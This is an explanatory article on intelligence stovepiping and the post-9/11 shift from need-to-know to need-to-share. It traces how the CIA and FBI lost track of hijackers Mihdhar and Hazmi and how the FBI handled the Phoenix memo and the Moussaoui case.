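# Intelligence Stovepiping and the Shift from Need-to-Know to Need-to-Share after 9/11

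## What do stovepiping, need-to-know and need-to-share mean?

Stovepiping means moving information up and down one organisation's own channel, cut off from what other organisations hold. The name comes from the metal pipe that carries a single stove's smoke straight up through the roof. Writers on intelligence mostly use the word as a complaint, and in the United States that complaint is tied above all to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Usama Bin Ladin, hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. Several government agencies had held information about the plotters before the attacks.

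Two official investigations examined how much information the agencies had held before the attacks. The House and Senate intelligence committees finished theirs first. Their Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002) found that nothing in the agencies' files gave the time, place or specific nature of the attacks, but that the agencies did have clearly relevant information, particularly "when considered for its collective significance". Collective significance matters because an item that means little in one office's files may mean a good deal beside an item in another's. The second investigation, by the 9/11 Commission, ended in July 2004. The Commission put part of the blame on the need-to-know rule and the habits that had grown up around it, and wanted a culture of "need-to-share" instead.

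Senator Richard Shelby's *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform* (2002) traces the worry about unshared intelligence back to Pearl Harbor. After that attack, American leaders concluded that commanders and departments could have blunted it by sharing their intelligence. This conclusion inspired the National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA partly to bring such intelligence together.

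### The agencies and their reports

*Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes the roles of the six agencies most important to the events of 2001. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran human sources abroad and analysed intelligence of every kind. It served the president first and had no domestic police powers. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigated terrorism inside the country from 56 field offices, mostly with the aim of prosecution. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepted foreign communications and broke codes. The State Department conducted diplomacy, and its consular officers handled visas and checked applicants against a terrorist watchlist. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) inspected travellers at ports of entry and patrolled the borders. The Federal Aviation Administration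 (FAA) wrote the security rules that airlines and airports had to carry out.

The Director of Central Intelligence nominally headed the "intelligence community", the collective name for U.S. intelligence agencies, but in practice he ran the CIA and coordinated the others' budget requests. Agencies under the Defense Department accounted for about 80 percent of intelligence spending, and he could not move their money. The INS and the FAA were not part of the community. The FAA had an intelligence unit of 40 people, which depended on what the FBI, the CIA and others sent it.

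Collectors gather raw intelligence, such as a single intercepted call, informant's story or photograph. Someone translates it if necessary, writes it up as a report and sends it to a set of readers. Analysts then compare it with other reports, judge how far to believe it and write an assessment, which is called finished intelligence. The best-known example is the President's Daily Brief, a classified daily paper for the president that CIA analysts compete to get their work into.

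All-source analysis draws on every kind of intelligence at once, including intercepts, human sources, images and public records. The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, practised it. Its Research and Analysis Branch employed university scholars to write reports that combined spies' accounts, intercepted messages, transcripts of radio broadcasts and ordinary publications. *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reorganising the government, justifies this approach on the grounds that "no one component holds all the relevant information".

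### Clearance, level and compartment

American secrecy rules rest largely on presidential orders. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The order in force in 2001 was Executive Order 12958, which Bill Clinton signed in April 1995. Another order has since replaced it, but the basic vocabulary has changed little.

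A classification level grades the harm that disclosing a piece of information could do. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels: "Confidential" for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, "Secret" for serious damage, and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level.

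Eligibility is only the first of three conditions for access. Under Clinton's order, printed in the Federal Register (1995), a person also had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. Need-to-know is the rule that a person gets restricted information only if a present duty requires it, whatever their clearance. The 1995 definition left the decision to an "authorized holder", someone who already had the document, so anyone who wanted it had to satisfy that person. Obama's 2009 definition refers more vaguely to a determination within the executive branch but keeps the same test of duty.

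A compartment narrows access further by limiting a body of restricted information to people on a named list. Two officers with identical Top Secret clearances may therefore read almost entirely different files. The orders provide for a formal version called a special access program. Under the 1995 order, only a few senior officials could create one, and only after finding that the information faced exceptional danger and that the normal rules for its classification level were not enough.

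For example, suppose that before the attacks an FBI agent is building a criminal case against associates of Bin Ladin. He has a Top Secret clearance and has signed the agreement. A colleague in the same building, who works on intelligence rather than prosecutions, has an NSA report about the same people. But the NSA had begun to put caveats on its reports about Bin Ladin, and as the 9/11 Commission recounted, these required approval before anyone shared the contents with criminal investigators or prosecutors. The colleague has to refuse to share the report until the NSA agrees, even though the agent is cleared, nobody doubts that he is trustworthy, and he plainly has a use for it.

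### The case for need-to-know, and its hidden assumption

Need-to-know limits how much a spy or leaker can betray by limiting what he can reach. Investigators who grant clearances make mistakes, and if every cleared officer could open every file, one mistake would expose everything. This is a good argument for the principle, though some of the practice was bureaucratic fussiness.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the Soviet Union the names of American operatives and agents, a number of whom died as a result. His fellow officers had protected and promoted him even though he was, in the Commission's view, obviously unreliable. When the CIA began working against terrorism, it had this painful case and a long fear of Soviet penetration in mind. It kept numerous restrictions on handling information, and its officers were deeply suspicious of emailing anything to other agencies.

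The Ames case only partly supports need-to-know, because he worked on Soviet counterintelligence and had good reason to see many of the names he sold. The rule does little against a traitor in the right post, but it stops him from also taking the secrets of every other post, which matters a great deal where lives depend on secrecy.

The 9/11 Commission objected that need-to-know implicitly assumes that one can tell in advance who will need the information, and that the risk of accidental disclosure outweighs the benefit of wider sharing. Both assumptions were defensible during the Cold War, when the agencies were counting Soviet tanks and missiles. Each agency concentrated on its own specialty, and they exchanged results in what the Commission called "formal, finished reports". It was not hard to list the people who needed a count of Soviet missiles, but it is much harder to predict who will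 need a scrap of information about a travelling terrorist. It might be a visa officer, an airport inspector, an aviation regulator or an FBI agent in an unexpected city.

Need-to-know is also somewhat circular, because people may have to demonstrate a need for a document that they do not know exists. The Commission described several ways that information failed to reach the people who needed it. Sometimes it was available on request, but nobody asked. The NSA, for example, had material that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, in January 2000. Sometimes an agency distributed the information, but in a compartmented channel. And sometimes a person asked for information that the holder could not share. Only in this last case does anyone refuse a request, which suggests that granting requests more generously would leave much of the problem unsolved.

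The commissioners wrote that counterintelligence concerns were "still real", and that the government had to weigh them against the harm caused by secrecy. At the time, officials had reason to fear punishment for sharing too much information, but not for sharing too little.

### Three kinds of stovepiping

The most common kind of stovepiping is horizontal, where information fails to pass between organisations or units at the same level. In the mid-1990s, staff of the House intelligence committee complained that each type of collection ran in its own "stovepipe". Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, told the 9/11 Commission that the executive branch was "stove-piped much like the four services were nearly 20 years ago", before Congress pushed the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines into joint commands. The commissioners had some sympathy with those who defended the separate channels. Each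 department had its own legal duties and needed intelligence to perform them, so many of these stoves were "legally and politically entitled to have cast-iron pipes of their own".

On the day of the attacks, the FAA's "no-fly" list held the names of 12 terrorist suspects, while TIPOFF, the State Department's list of known and suspected terrorists, held some 60,000. The longtime chief of the FAA's civil aviation security division testified that he had not known about TIPOFF until he heard someone mention it at a public hearing in January 2004. Secrecy cannot fully explain this gap, since the FAA had access to some of the TIPOFF data but, according to the 9/11 Commission, apparently found it too difficult to use.

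Stovepiping can also be vertical, when information, or the doubts attached to it, fails to pass between lower and higher levels of one organisation. The head of the FAA, Jane Garvey, for example, was unaware of a great deal of information about hijacking threats that her own intelligence unit held. Neither she nor her deputy routinely read the daily intelligence, and staff screened what they did see. The doubts matter as much as the facts, because a leader who receives a report without the analyst's reservations about its source is worse informed than the analyst and has no way of noticing it.

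Stovepiping can also mean almost the opposite of these uses: sending raw reports straight to leaders without the checks on sources and claims that analysts would normally make. The usual example is "The Stovepipe", Seymour Hersh's October 2003 article in The New Yorker on how the Bush administration made its case that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. A column in the Sun Journal explained his term as shooting unconfirmed reports, without analysis, up to decision-makers. In The New York Review of Books, Michael Massing summarised Hersh's account of the Office of Special Plans, a unit that the Pentagon set up to sift for data supporting the administration's claims. Hersh seems to have used the word rather broadly, since WBUR's *artificial intelligence* (2003), a radio programme's page about his reporting, applies it to gaps, overrides and manipulations alike. In *Seymour Hersh's Pipedream*,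 Hans accused Hersh of failing to vet his own story about how papers on uranium from Niger came to be forged, the same failure Hersh had found in officials. That dispute is about what happened and does not affect the term's meaning.

When information is stuck in one agency, the obvious remedy is to let more people see it. But when an unchecked report has reached the president's advisers, showing it to more people may only spread the error, unless some of them can say that the source is bad.

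### Where "need-to-share" came from

The phrase "need-to-share" became prominent in the summer of 2004, when the 9/11 Commission wrote in its July report that agencies uphold "a 'need-to-know' culture of information protection" and do not promote "a 'need-to-share' culture of integration". The Commission used need-to-share to describe a culture in which holders of information are expected to make it available to others. The commissioners wrote that agencies felt they owned the information they had gathered at public expense, when they should feel an obligation to repay taxpayers by making it available.

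It is doubtful that the commissioners coined the phrase. Baird and Barksdale (2004), the co-chairs of a national security task force at the Markle Foundation, a private charity, used it in an opinion piece that seems to date from the same month. They wanted the country to replace its "'need to know' Cold War mentality" with a culture based on the "need to share". The Commission knew of the task force's work, since its report praises the task force's plan for a "trusted information network". The slogan spread quickly. By 3 August the task force had released a statement titled *Moving from 'Need to Know' to 'Need to Share'*, the title Dempsey (2004) gave to his review of the Commission's recommendations.

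Under need-to-know, a person who wants a document must justify having it. Both groups wanted to shift that burden to the holder, who under need-to-share is expected to make the document available in some usable form and must justify withholding it. Neither group proposed that everyone should see everything, although the slogan suggests this if taken literally. The Commission still wanted rules on who could see the sensitive details and a record of who had looked at them.

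Sharing still carried a real risk, as people inside the agencies said at the time. In Nextgov's *Intelligence officials clamor for information sharing* (2004), Robert McGraw, a technical director at the NSA, accepted that laws and policies built on the need-to-know standard would have to change. But he warned that a shared network would inevitably create new risks because it would rely on access controls instead of the physically separate networks the agencies had used.

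The commissioners noted that officials had been trying hard to share information since the attacks, and were circulating practically every reported threat, "however dubious", even to the president. But they thought "information sharing" was too narrow a label for what had failed in 2001, because it described a symptom. In each missed opportunity they examined, nobody had been firmly in charge of the case, with the power to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government and make sure someone acted on it.

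## How did the agencies lose track of two of the hijackers?

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi were two of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 and crashed it into the Pentagon. By then the CIA had known for twenty months who Mihdhar was and that he held a U.S. visa. The 9/11 Commission and the inspectors general of the CIA and the Justice Department later went through the case almost cable by cable, and found several points at which a single message or question might have led the FBI to start looking for the two men. Most of the officers and analysts involved appear in the public record only under pseudonyms such as "John" and "Jane".

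### Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok

In late 1999 NSA analysts studying communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East learned that several members of "an operational cadre" planned to travel to Kuala Lumpur in early January (9/11 Commission, 2004). The analysts had only three first names, Nawaf, Salem and Khalid. A CIA desk officer noticed links to the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa and guessed that something more sinister was going on.

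The NSA could have supplied Nawaf's surname. Its database held earlier material from the same sources, and a search would have shown that he was probably Nawaf al Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid. With that name, anyone could have asked the State Department, whose records showed that Hazmi and Khalid had received US visas in the same city, Jeddah, on almost the same day. Nobody asked either agency. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a later chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, explains that the NSA saw itself as a support agency for customers such as the CIA. It tried to respond energetically to any request but "waited to be asked".

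The CIA soon worked out that Khalid was Khalid al Mihdhar and followed his journey from Yemen to Kuala Lumpur, where he arrived on 5 January 2000. Surveillance teams watched him meet other Arabs whom they could not yet identify. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which included a unit devoted to Bin Ladin, briefed the agency's leaders about the gathering, and word reached White House staff and the FBI's director, Louis Freeh. The FBI noted that the CIA had the lead and would tell the bureau if a domestic angle arose.

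On 8 January Mihdhar and two companions suddenly flew to Bangkok. Officials later learned that one companion was called "Alhazmi", but they did not recognize the name. The warning reached Bangkok too late for anyone to pick up the men at the airport, and they disappeared into the city.

CIA headquarters was slow to grasp that the men had been lost. On 12 January the head of the Bin Ladin unit told his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing. The next day U.S. officials in Bangkok reported the loss, and Thai officials put the names on a watchlist in case the men tried to leave the country. On 14 January the unit's head told his superiors that officials were still tracking the men, who had now dispersed to various countries. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone was tracking them. On 15 January Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles.

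Nobody had decided to stop the operation. The head of the unit recalled that he had not seen it as his job to direct what should be done, and that his overworked staff had perhaps eased off after weeks of emergency work on plots timed for the millennium.

### The visa and the unsent message

CIA officers had learned in the first days of January, before the men reached Bangkok, that Mihdhar had a multiple-entry US visa and that he had listed New York as his destination on the application.

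"Dwight", an FBI agent on loan to the Bin Ladin unit, read this on 5 January and drafted a message to the FBI the same morning. He could not send it, because only the unit's supervisors could release such messages. CIA computer records show that a desk officer, on the instruction of the unit's deputy chief, added a note that afternoon asking him to hold off for now. About a week later Dwight emailed the deputy chief to ask whether the message was a "no go" or whether he should rework it. The CIA could find no reply, and the message never reached the FBI.

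Investigators also nearly missed the draft. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, the Justice Department inspector general's chapter on the case, says his staff noticed the draft's title in February 2004 while reading a list of CIA documents that FBI employees had opened. Nobody had told them about it before. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) appears to attribute the failure to a message that was in the wrong format or needed editing. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with an instruction to hold the message. The people involved all told investigators that they did not remember the message.

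The visa information may have reached the FBI by another route. On the evening of 5 January, the desk officer who had typed the note sent a cable to several CIA stations, reporting that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. She later could not remember who had told her this. The CIA Office of Inspector General could neither confirm nor rule out that the FBI received them, and found no sign that anyone at the Counterterrorist Center had checked. The 9/11 Commission, however, stated that the FBI received none of the visa information.

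The Commission is probably right that the CIA did not tell the FBI about the visa. A CIA officer stationed at FBI headquarters briefed two FBI supervisors about the Malaysian meeting that week, then wrote down exactly what he had told them in case the bureau complained later. His notes do not mention a visa, and both supervisors said they would have recognised its importance at once. But the FBI's case rests largely on the absence of records and on what people say they would have done, so it is still possible that the CIA passed on the information without documenting it.

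### The March cable and its readers

In early March 2000, CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Nawaf al Hazmi, whose full name they now knew, had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. They had no information about Mihdhar's departure, although he had been on the same flight. One office that received the cable noted it "with interest". Nobody told the FBI or gave either name to TIPOFF, the State Department's watchlist.

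The CIA Office of Inspector General found that between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people read one or more of six cables about the pair's travel. They included officers overseas and at headquarters, analysts, managers and junior staff, as well as officers on loan from the NSA and the FBI. Not all of these readers may have known the whole story, since someone who read only one cable might have missed the visa or the flight. But some of them had several chances to look again over the next 18 months.

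The watchlist failure is especially hard to blame on secrecy. In December 1999, less than a month before the Malaysian meeting, the Counterterrorist Center reminded every CIA field office of its duty to report suspected terrorists for the watchlist. The inspector general nevertheless concluded that the agency had no "coherent, functioning watchlisting program", and blamed excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and mismanagement.

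The Bin Ladin unit's division of work made this worse. An FBI agent normally follows a case from beginning to end, but the unit's desk officers did not work that way. When the trail went cold in January, the officer who had been following Mihdhar moved on to other things. Several people in the unit opened the March cable, but by then no one was responsible for following it up.

The FBI employees on loan to the unit might have noticed what their CIA colleagues missed, but they had no shared understanding of their job. According to *Two September 11 Hijackers*, one tried to read every incoming cable and found the volume overwhelming. His successor, who arrived that summer, did not think reading them all was his job. A third understood his role as the "eyes and ears" of the FBI's New York office, but generally chose what to read by the subject line. None of the FBI employees on loan opened the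 March cable.

By this time the two men had moved to San Diego. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) found that they had lodged in the home of an FBI source. In June 2000 Mihdhar left for Yemen, so he would have to pass through American border controls again to take part in the plot.

### A link to the bombing of the *Cole*

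On 12 October 2000 al-Qaeda operatives steered a boat full of explosives into the USS *Cole*, an American destroyer refuelling in Yemen, killing 17 sailors. Yemeni investigators learned from two suspects that a man called Khallad had helped direct the attack. An FBI agent recognised the name because a source the FBI and CIA handled jointly had already described him.

The Bin Ladin unit briefly suspected that Khallad and Mihdhar were the same person. In early January 2001, officers tested this by showing the joint source two surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The source did not recognise Mihdhar, but he was 90 percent certain that the man in the other photograph was Khallad.

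This made the year-old meeting look much more serious. Mihdhar, who had a US visa, had apparently been with a man who helped kill 17 Americans. Yet *The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on 2001, reports no effort by the CIA to resume the search for him. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, and Cofer Black, head of the Counterterrorist Center, testified that the FBI had access to the identification from the beginning. The Commission concluded that this was wrong after examining documents that the drafters of the testimony had not seen.

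It also found that the CIA officer and FBI agent handling the source were friends. The source spoke almost no English, the FBI agent did not understand his languages, and security concerns kept their meetings short, so the CIA officer usually did not stop to translate for the agent. The FBI agent later received the reports that the CIA circulated to other agencies, but the identification appeared only in the CIA's internal operational reports, which he could not see. The CIA officer later did not remember the identification, and may not have understood why it mattered.

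### New York, 11 June 2001

In May 2001, amid many reports of threats, "John", a CIA official on loan to the FBI, remembered the Malaysian meeting. He and a colleague reread the old cables, including those on Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, and he concluded that "something bad was definitely up". But he was thinking about Southeast Asia, and he did not try to find out whether either man was in the United States or raise the possibility with his FBI counterpart. He later told the 9/11 Commission that the CIA tended to play a "zone defense", in which each officer watches an area, while the FBI plays "man-to-man".

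His review did lead to a meeting. He gave three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to "Jane", an FBI analyst assigned to the *Cole* investigation, who took them to New York on 11 June. "Dave", a CIA analyst, and "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the Bin Ladin unit, went with her. They met the FBI agents conducting the criminal investigation of the *Cole* bombing. Jane showed the agents the photographs and asked whether they recognised one particular suspect. The agents wanted to know who the people in the photographs were and why anyone had followed them.

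Jane knew Mihdhar's name and had found the original NSA reports in a shared intelligence database. The reports linked him to the suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, which the agents would have connected with their own work on the embassy bombings. Jane did not tell the agents what was in the reports. They carried NSA caveats, and she could not share them with criminal investigators without permission from the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, the Justice Department office that handled applications for intelligence wiretaps.

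Dave also knew about the visa, the plan to visit New York, Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and the source who had placed Mihdhar with Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said that, as a CIA analyst, he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers.

Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new US visa. Nobody was looking for him when he flew to New York on 4 July.

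### Why there was a wall

Jane held back the NSA reports because of "the wall", the rules and habits that kept FBI intelligence investigations apart from criminal ones. The wall grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The act let a special court approve wiretaps and searches if there was probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent. The government had to certify that the purpose was to obtain foreign intelligence. Without that requirement, prosecutors might have used intelligence wiretaps to avoid the stricter requirements for a criminal warrant.

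Judges asked whether foreign intelligence was the "primary purpose" of the surveillance. The leading decision, from 1980, held that the government could fail this test once prosecutors took a central role in an investigation. A court might then throw out the evidence. The FISA court could also refuse a warrant if it suspected that the government really wanted one for a prosecution. But Congress had expected intelligence agents to pass on evidence of crimes, and the act did not specify how.

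Until the mid-1990s the Justice Department relied on an unwritten policy for contact between the FBI and prosecutors during intelligence investigations. After Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was arrested for spying for Moscow, the new head of the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, Richard Scruggs, worried that prosecutors and the FBI had worked together too closely on the case. He proposed that the FBI should need his office's permission for such contact, and wrote of a "Chinese Wall" between the two sides. The FBI and the department's Criminal Division objected that this would discourage useful contact.

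The Attorney General settled the dispute in July 1995 with a set of written procedures, which rejected Scruggs's demand for sole control. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General described what they required:

- The FBI had to notify the Criminal Division when the facts reasonably indicated a significant federal crime.
- Prosecutors could give advice that would keep a criminal case possible, but they could not direct or control the investigation.
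- The Office of Intelligence Policy and Review oversaw these contacts, and the FBI had to keep a log of them.

So the procedures allowed the FBI to talk to prosecutors and sometimes required it to. In practice, the FBI consulted them far less than before. Its agents came to understand from Scruggs's office that they could lose a wiretap if they consulted prosecutors at all, so they waited until they were ready to close the intelligence investigation. The legal risk was real, but they probably exaggerated it. In a January 1995 draft opinion, the Justice Department's own lawyers had advised that courts deferred greatly to the government in these cases and that some involvement by prosecutors carried no undue risk.

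Between about 1995 and 1997 the FBI began to build a second wall, inside the bureau, between agents on intelligence cases and agents on criminal cases. A designated person decided what could pass between them. In 2000 the FISA court began to require written certification that the Justice Department had kept the two sides apart, which gave staff another reason to be careful. By 2001 an analyst such as Jane was dealing with a statute, the Attorney General's procedures, court requirements and the NSA's own markings, and could easily mistake one for another.

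### The search marked "Routine"

That summer John informally asked Mary to go through the Kuala Lumpur cables again in her free time. She began on 24 July and found a cable about Mihdhar's visa the same day. On 21 August she found the March 2000 cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately saw what it meant.

Mary and Jane went to the INS, which told them on 22 August that Mihdhar had entered the country on 4 July. The INS had no record of Hazmi leaving, but the two women wrongly assumed that he had left with Mihdhar the year before. On 24 August both men's names finally went onto the TIPOFF watchlist. The listing could have stopped the men at a consulate or a border, but they were already in the country, and the FAA kept its own, much shorter no-fly list.

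Jane drafted a request for the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar. She told an agent there about it by phone, but did not send it until 28 August. She wrote to the agent that she wanted him to start as soon as possible, but she marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

One of the criminal agents on the *Cole* case read the request and wanted to help. Jane told him that the wall kept him out of any search for Mihdhar, and that he had to destroy his copy because it contained NSA information. He asked her to consult the FBI's national security lawyers. She told him they had said that only intelligence agents could look for Mihdhar or attend an interview with him. The agent replied angrily that "someday someone will die". Jane wrote back that she was not making up the rules.

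The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules. The FBI wanted Mihdhar because of his possible connection to the *Cole* bombing, so the agent could have searched for him under the already open criminal case. The NSA had also approved giving the agent its information. Because of the misunderstanding, the agents who knew the most about al-Qaeda and had the most experience finding suspects were kept out of the search.

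The job went instead to a single intelligence agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He started a few days later, checked local criminal and driving-licence records, and tried the hotel Mihdhar had put on his entry form. On 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles. The Commission thought a larger and quite different effort might have found the two men, who had been using their real names, but only with luck.

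The FBI's leaders did not know about the search, so they could not have added people to it. The Commission found no evidence that anyone above a deputy section chief had discussed it in substance, and the bureau's acting director learned of it on the day of the attacks. No one connected the search with the summer's warnings of a major attack, or with the FBI's arrest that August of Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student.

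### Where each piece of information stopped

Several of these breaks had more than one cause, so the table's last column lists the one that seems to have mattered most.

| Date | Information | Who held it | Who lacked it | Main reason it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Hazmi's full name and US visa | NSA and State Department | CIA | Nobody asked |
| January 2000 | Mihdhar's US visa | CIA | FBI and watchlist staff | Nobody owned the follow-up after a supervisor put the message on hold |
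| January 2000 | The loss of the trail in Bangkok | CIA officers in Bangkok and the Bin Ladin unit | FBI and INS | Nobody owned the follow-up |
| March 2000 | Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | CIA | FBI and watchlist staff | Nobody owned the follow-up |
| January 2001 | Khallad's link to Mihdhar | CIA | FBI investigators on the *Cole* case | The CIA officer may have missed its significance |
| June 2001 | NSA reports on Mihdhar | Jane | FBI agents in New York | A marking forbade it |
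| June 2001 | The visa, the flight and the link to Khallad | Dave | Jane and the FBI agents in New York | Nobody asked, and Dave thought he could not answer |
| August 2001 | Mihdhar's return to the United States | FBI headquarters and the New York office | FBI leaders | Staff missed its significance and marked the search "Routine" |

Restrictions on access explain less of this failure than accounts of a need-to-know culture suggest. In June, a marking on the NSA reports clearly prevented them from being shared. In August, the staff still believed that the rules forbade sharing, although the NSA had given permission. Restrictions also played a part when Dave believed he could not answer the FBI's questions, and when the FBI agent on the *Cole* case could not see internal CIA reports. But the most damaging failures came earlier, in the first three months of 2000, when dozens of people inside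 the CIA had access to the relevant cables and no rule prevented the agency from putting the two men on a watchlist.

When the 9/11 Commission asked who was responsible for managing the case, James Pavitt, the CIA's deputy director for operations, answered in effect that everyone was. The field offices ran operations, headquarters supported them, and the Counterterrorist Center was supposed to coordinate all of it. The Commission compared the agencies to specialists in a hospital who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. Someone in that role, in charge of the search for Mihdhar, would have had a reason to ask the NSA for names, follow up on the unsent message, and read the March cable as news about an open case.

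Wider sharing would probably still have made a difference. A CIA officer told the FBI about the Malaysian meeting in January 2000, but the only reader known to have tried to tell the FBI about the visa was Dwight, one of its own agents. Mary, the analyst who finally understood the March cable, was also from the FBI. John, a CIA official, had read much the same material and kept thinking about Malaysia. Most of the CIA's readers saw a visa for the United States as a detail in a foreign operation, but to someone from the FBI it meant that a terrorist suspect might be on his way to the country.

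## Why did the FBI not know what its own agents knew?

The FBI also had trouble passing information up and down its own ranks. In the summer of 2001, agents in Phoenix and Minneapolis separately wrote to headquarters about men who were studying aviation and seemed to sympathise with terrorists. Both warnings reached the analysts and supervisors who handled everyday requests from the field, but the FBI's head of counterterrorism apparently heard of neither before the attacks.

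### The Phoenix memo

Kenneth Williams, a special agent in Phoenix, had worked on international terrorism for almost ten years. In May 2001, after briefly investigating arson, he reviewed his squad's files and noticed how many of the people in them were training in aviation. He described his concerns in a memo dated 10 July. Hill (2002), staff director of the Joint Inquiry, later told Congress what happened to the memo in *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication*.

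Williams suspected that Bin Ladin was sending students to American aviation colleges so that they could take jobs in the industry and one day attack it. He described about ten people. The main one, a student in Prescott, Arizona, had told Williams that American forces were legitimate targets. Williams had seen photographs of Bin Ladin and of Ibn Khattab, a Jordanian-born rebel commander in Chechnya, on the student's walls. He asked headquarters to list the country's aviation colleges, have field offices contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies, and consider seeking visa information on foreigners who applied to the schools.

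He was thinking of a bomb on board or a mechanic who knew how to make an aircraft crash, and did not foresee the attacks. He had no information about a particular plot, so he marked the memo "Routine" and expected to wait at least a couple of months for an answer.

The Phoenix office did not put the memo on the FBI's computer system until 27 July. Williams had addressed it to six people at headquarters, including the chiefs of two units, and to two agents in New York. He had also set a "lead", the FBI's term for a request that another office do something. A clerk assigned the lead to an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, which handled groups outside the bureau's main categories. She thought it belonged with the FBI's Bin Ladin unit, and an analyst there agreed to deal with it. The first analyst's unit chief had told staff to close leads promptly. On 7 August she closed this one,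 noting that they would take no action for now but would return to the issue. The system therefore showed the request as completed, although nobody had started work on it.

The Bin Ladin unit's analyst doubted the theory. She told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that Khattab had never taken operational directions from Bin Ladin, and that Middle Eastern men had long trained at American flight schools because they were cheaper and better than others. She listed things to check on a yellow sticky note and mentioned the memo to her acting unit chief, who did not read it. She also emailed the memo to an analyst in Portland, asking if anything in it stood out. The Portland analyst took the message as information only and did not reply. Work on the *Cole* bombing and on threats of imminent attack filled the next five weeks, and the research never began.

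In New York, an agent on the Bin Ladin squad read the memo in August and thought it was wrong. He considered the main subject's connection to Bin Ladin "tenuous, at best". But Williams had marked New York's lead "read and clear", which meant that the office did not have to respond, and the agent did not share his objections. Williams had written in the memo that he wanted comments, and would presumably have wanted to hear that an expert on Bin Ladin disagreed with him.

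Nobody had broken a rule. Analysts were allowed to accept, postpone and close leads without telling a supervisor. The inspector general blamed this arrangement more than the people who worked under it. The memo needed what the FBI called strategic analysis, which meant studying terrorist groups and their likely methods rather than helping with a particular case. The division responsible for this work had only one analyst assigned to Bin Ladin in 2001, and she transferred to another unit in July. Operational units had taken five other analysts and could block what the remaining ones wrote. A New York supervisor had stopped a proposed report on signs that al-Qaeda was planning an attack because he worried the FBI might have to disclose it in a prosecution.

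### The Moussaoui case

On 15 August, a flight school near Minneapolis phoned the FBI about a student named Zacarias Moussaoui. He apparently had no pilot's licence and only about 50 hours in light aircraft, yet he had paid at least $8,000 in cash to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. He was a French citizen who had overstayed his permitted entry, so immigration agents arrested him the next day. He could not convincingly explain the $32,000 in his bank account. The Minneapolis agents suspected that he meant to hijack an airliner, and they wanted to search his laptop.

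The agents could seek a criminal warrant, which required probable cause to believe there had been a crime, or a FISA warrant, which required probable cause to believe that Moussaoui was the agent of a foreign power (which could be a terrorist group). Headquarters advised against seeking a criminal warrant first because, if a judge refused it, the FISA court might think the FBI was using its intelligence powers to rescue a criminal case. The same worry had led to the wall.

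On 22 August the FBI's Paris office passed on French information connecting Moussaoui with Khattab, the Chechen rebel commander. The headquarters supervisor handling the case believed Khattab's group did not qualify under FISA because it was not a "recognized" foreign power, and told Minneapolis to connect Moussaoui to al-Qaeda instead. FISA has no such requirement. The FBI's deputy general counsel later told Hill's staff that the bureau could seek a warrant for an agent of any international terrorist group, including the Chechen rebels. Hill estimated that this mistake wasted most of three weeks. Her chronology suggests it was closer to one week, because headquarters had turned to deporting Moussaoui soon after 28 August.

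Even on a correct reading of the law, the agents might not have got their warrant. Several FBI lawyers thought there was too little evidence linking Moussaoui to any foreign power, and the inspector general concluded that probable cause was not clear. But the inspector general also found that the supervisor had consulted four of the lawyers, none of whom was responsible for the request from beginning to end. None of the four spoke to the Minneapolis agents or saw the documents the agents had drafted.

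The supervisor also cut the request's passage about ties between the rebels and al-Qaeda. He told Hill's staff that he would have restored and expanded it if the lawyers had accepted the rebels as a foreign power. Nobody consulted the Justice Department's experts on FISA, although the head of the FBI's national security lawyers had never seen headquarters and a field office disagree so strongly.

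The two offices also disagreed about the danger. On 27 August the headquarters supervisor complained that Minneapolis was getting people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor recalled answering that this was what he wanted, because he was trying to stop Moussaoui from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. He later told investigators that he had no reason to suspect such a plan and had only been trying to get headquarters' attention. The headquarters supervisor did not remember the exchange.

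After headquarters gave up on the FISA warrant, the FBI no longer had any reason to avoid asking for a criminal one, but nobody revisited the idea. The FBI instead arranged to deport Moussaoui to France on 17 September so that French officials could search his belongings and share what they found.

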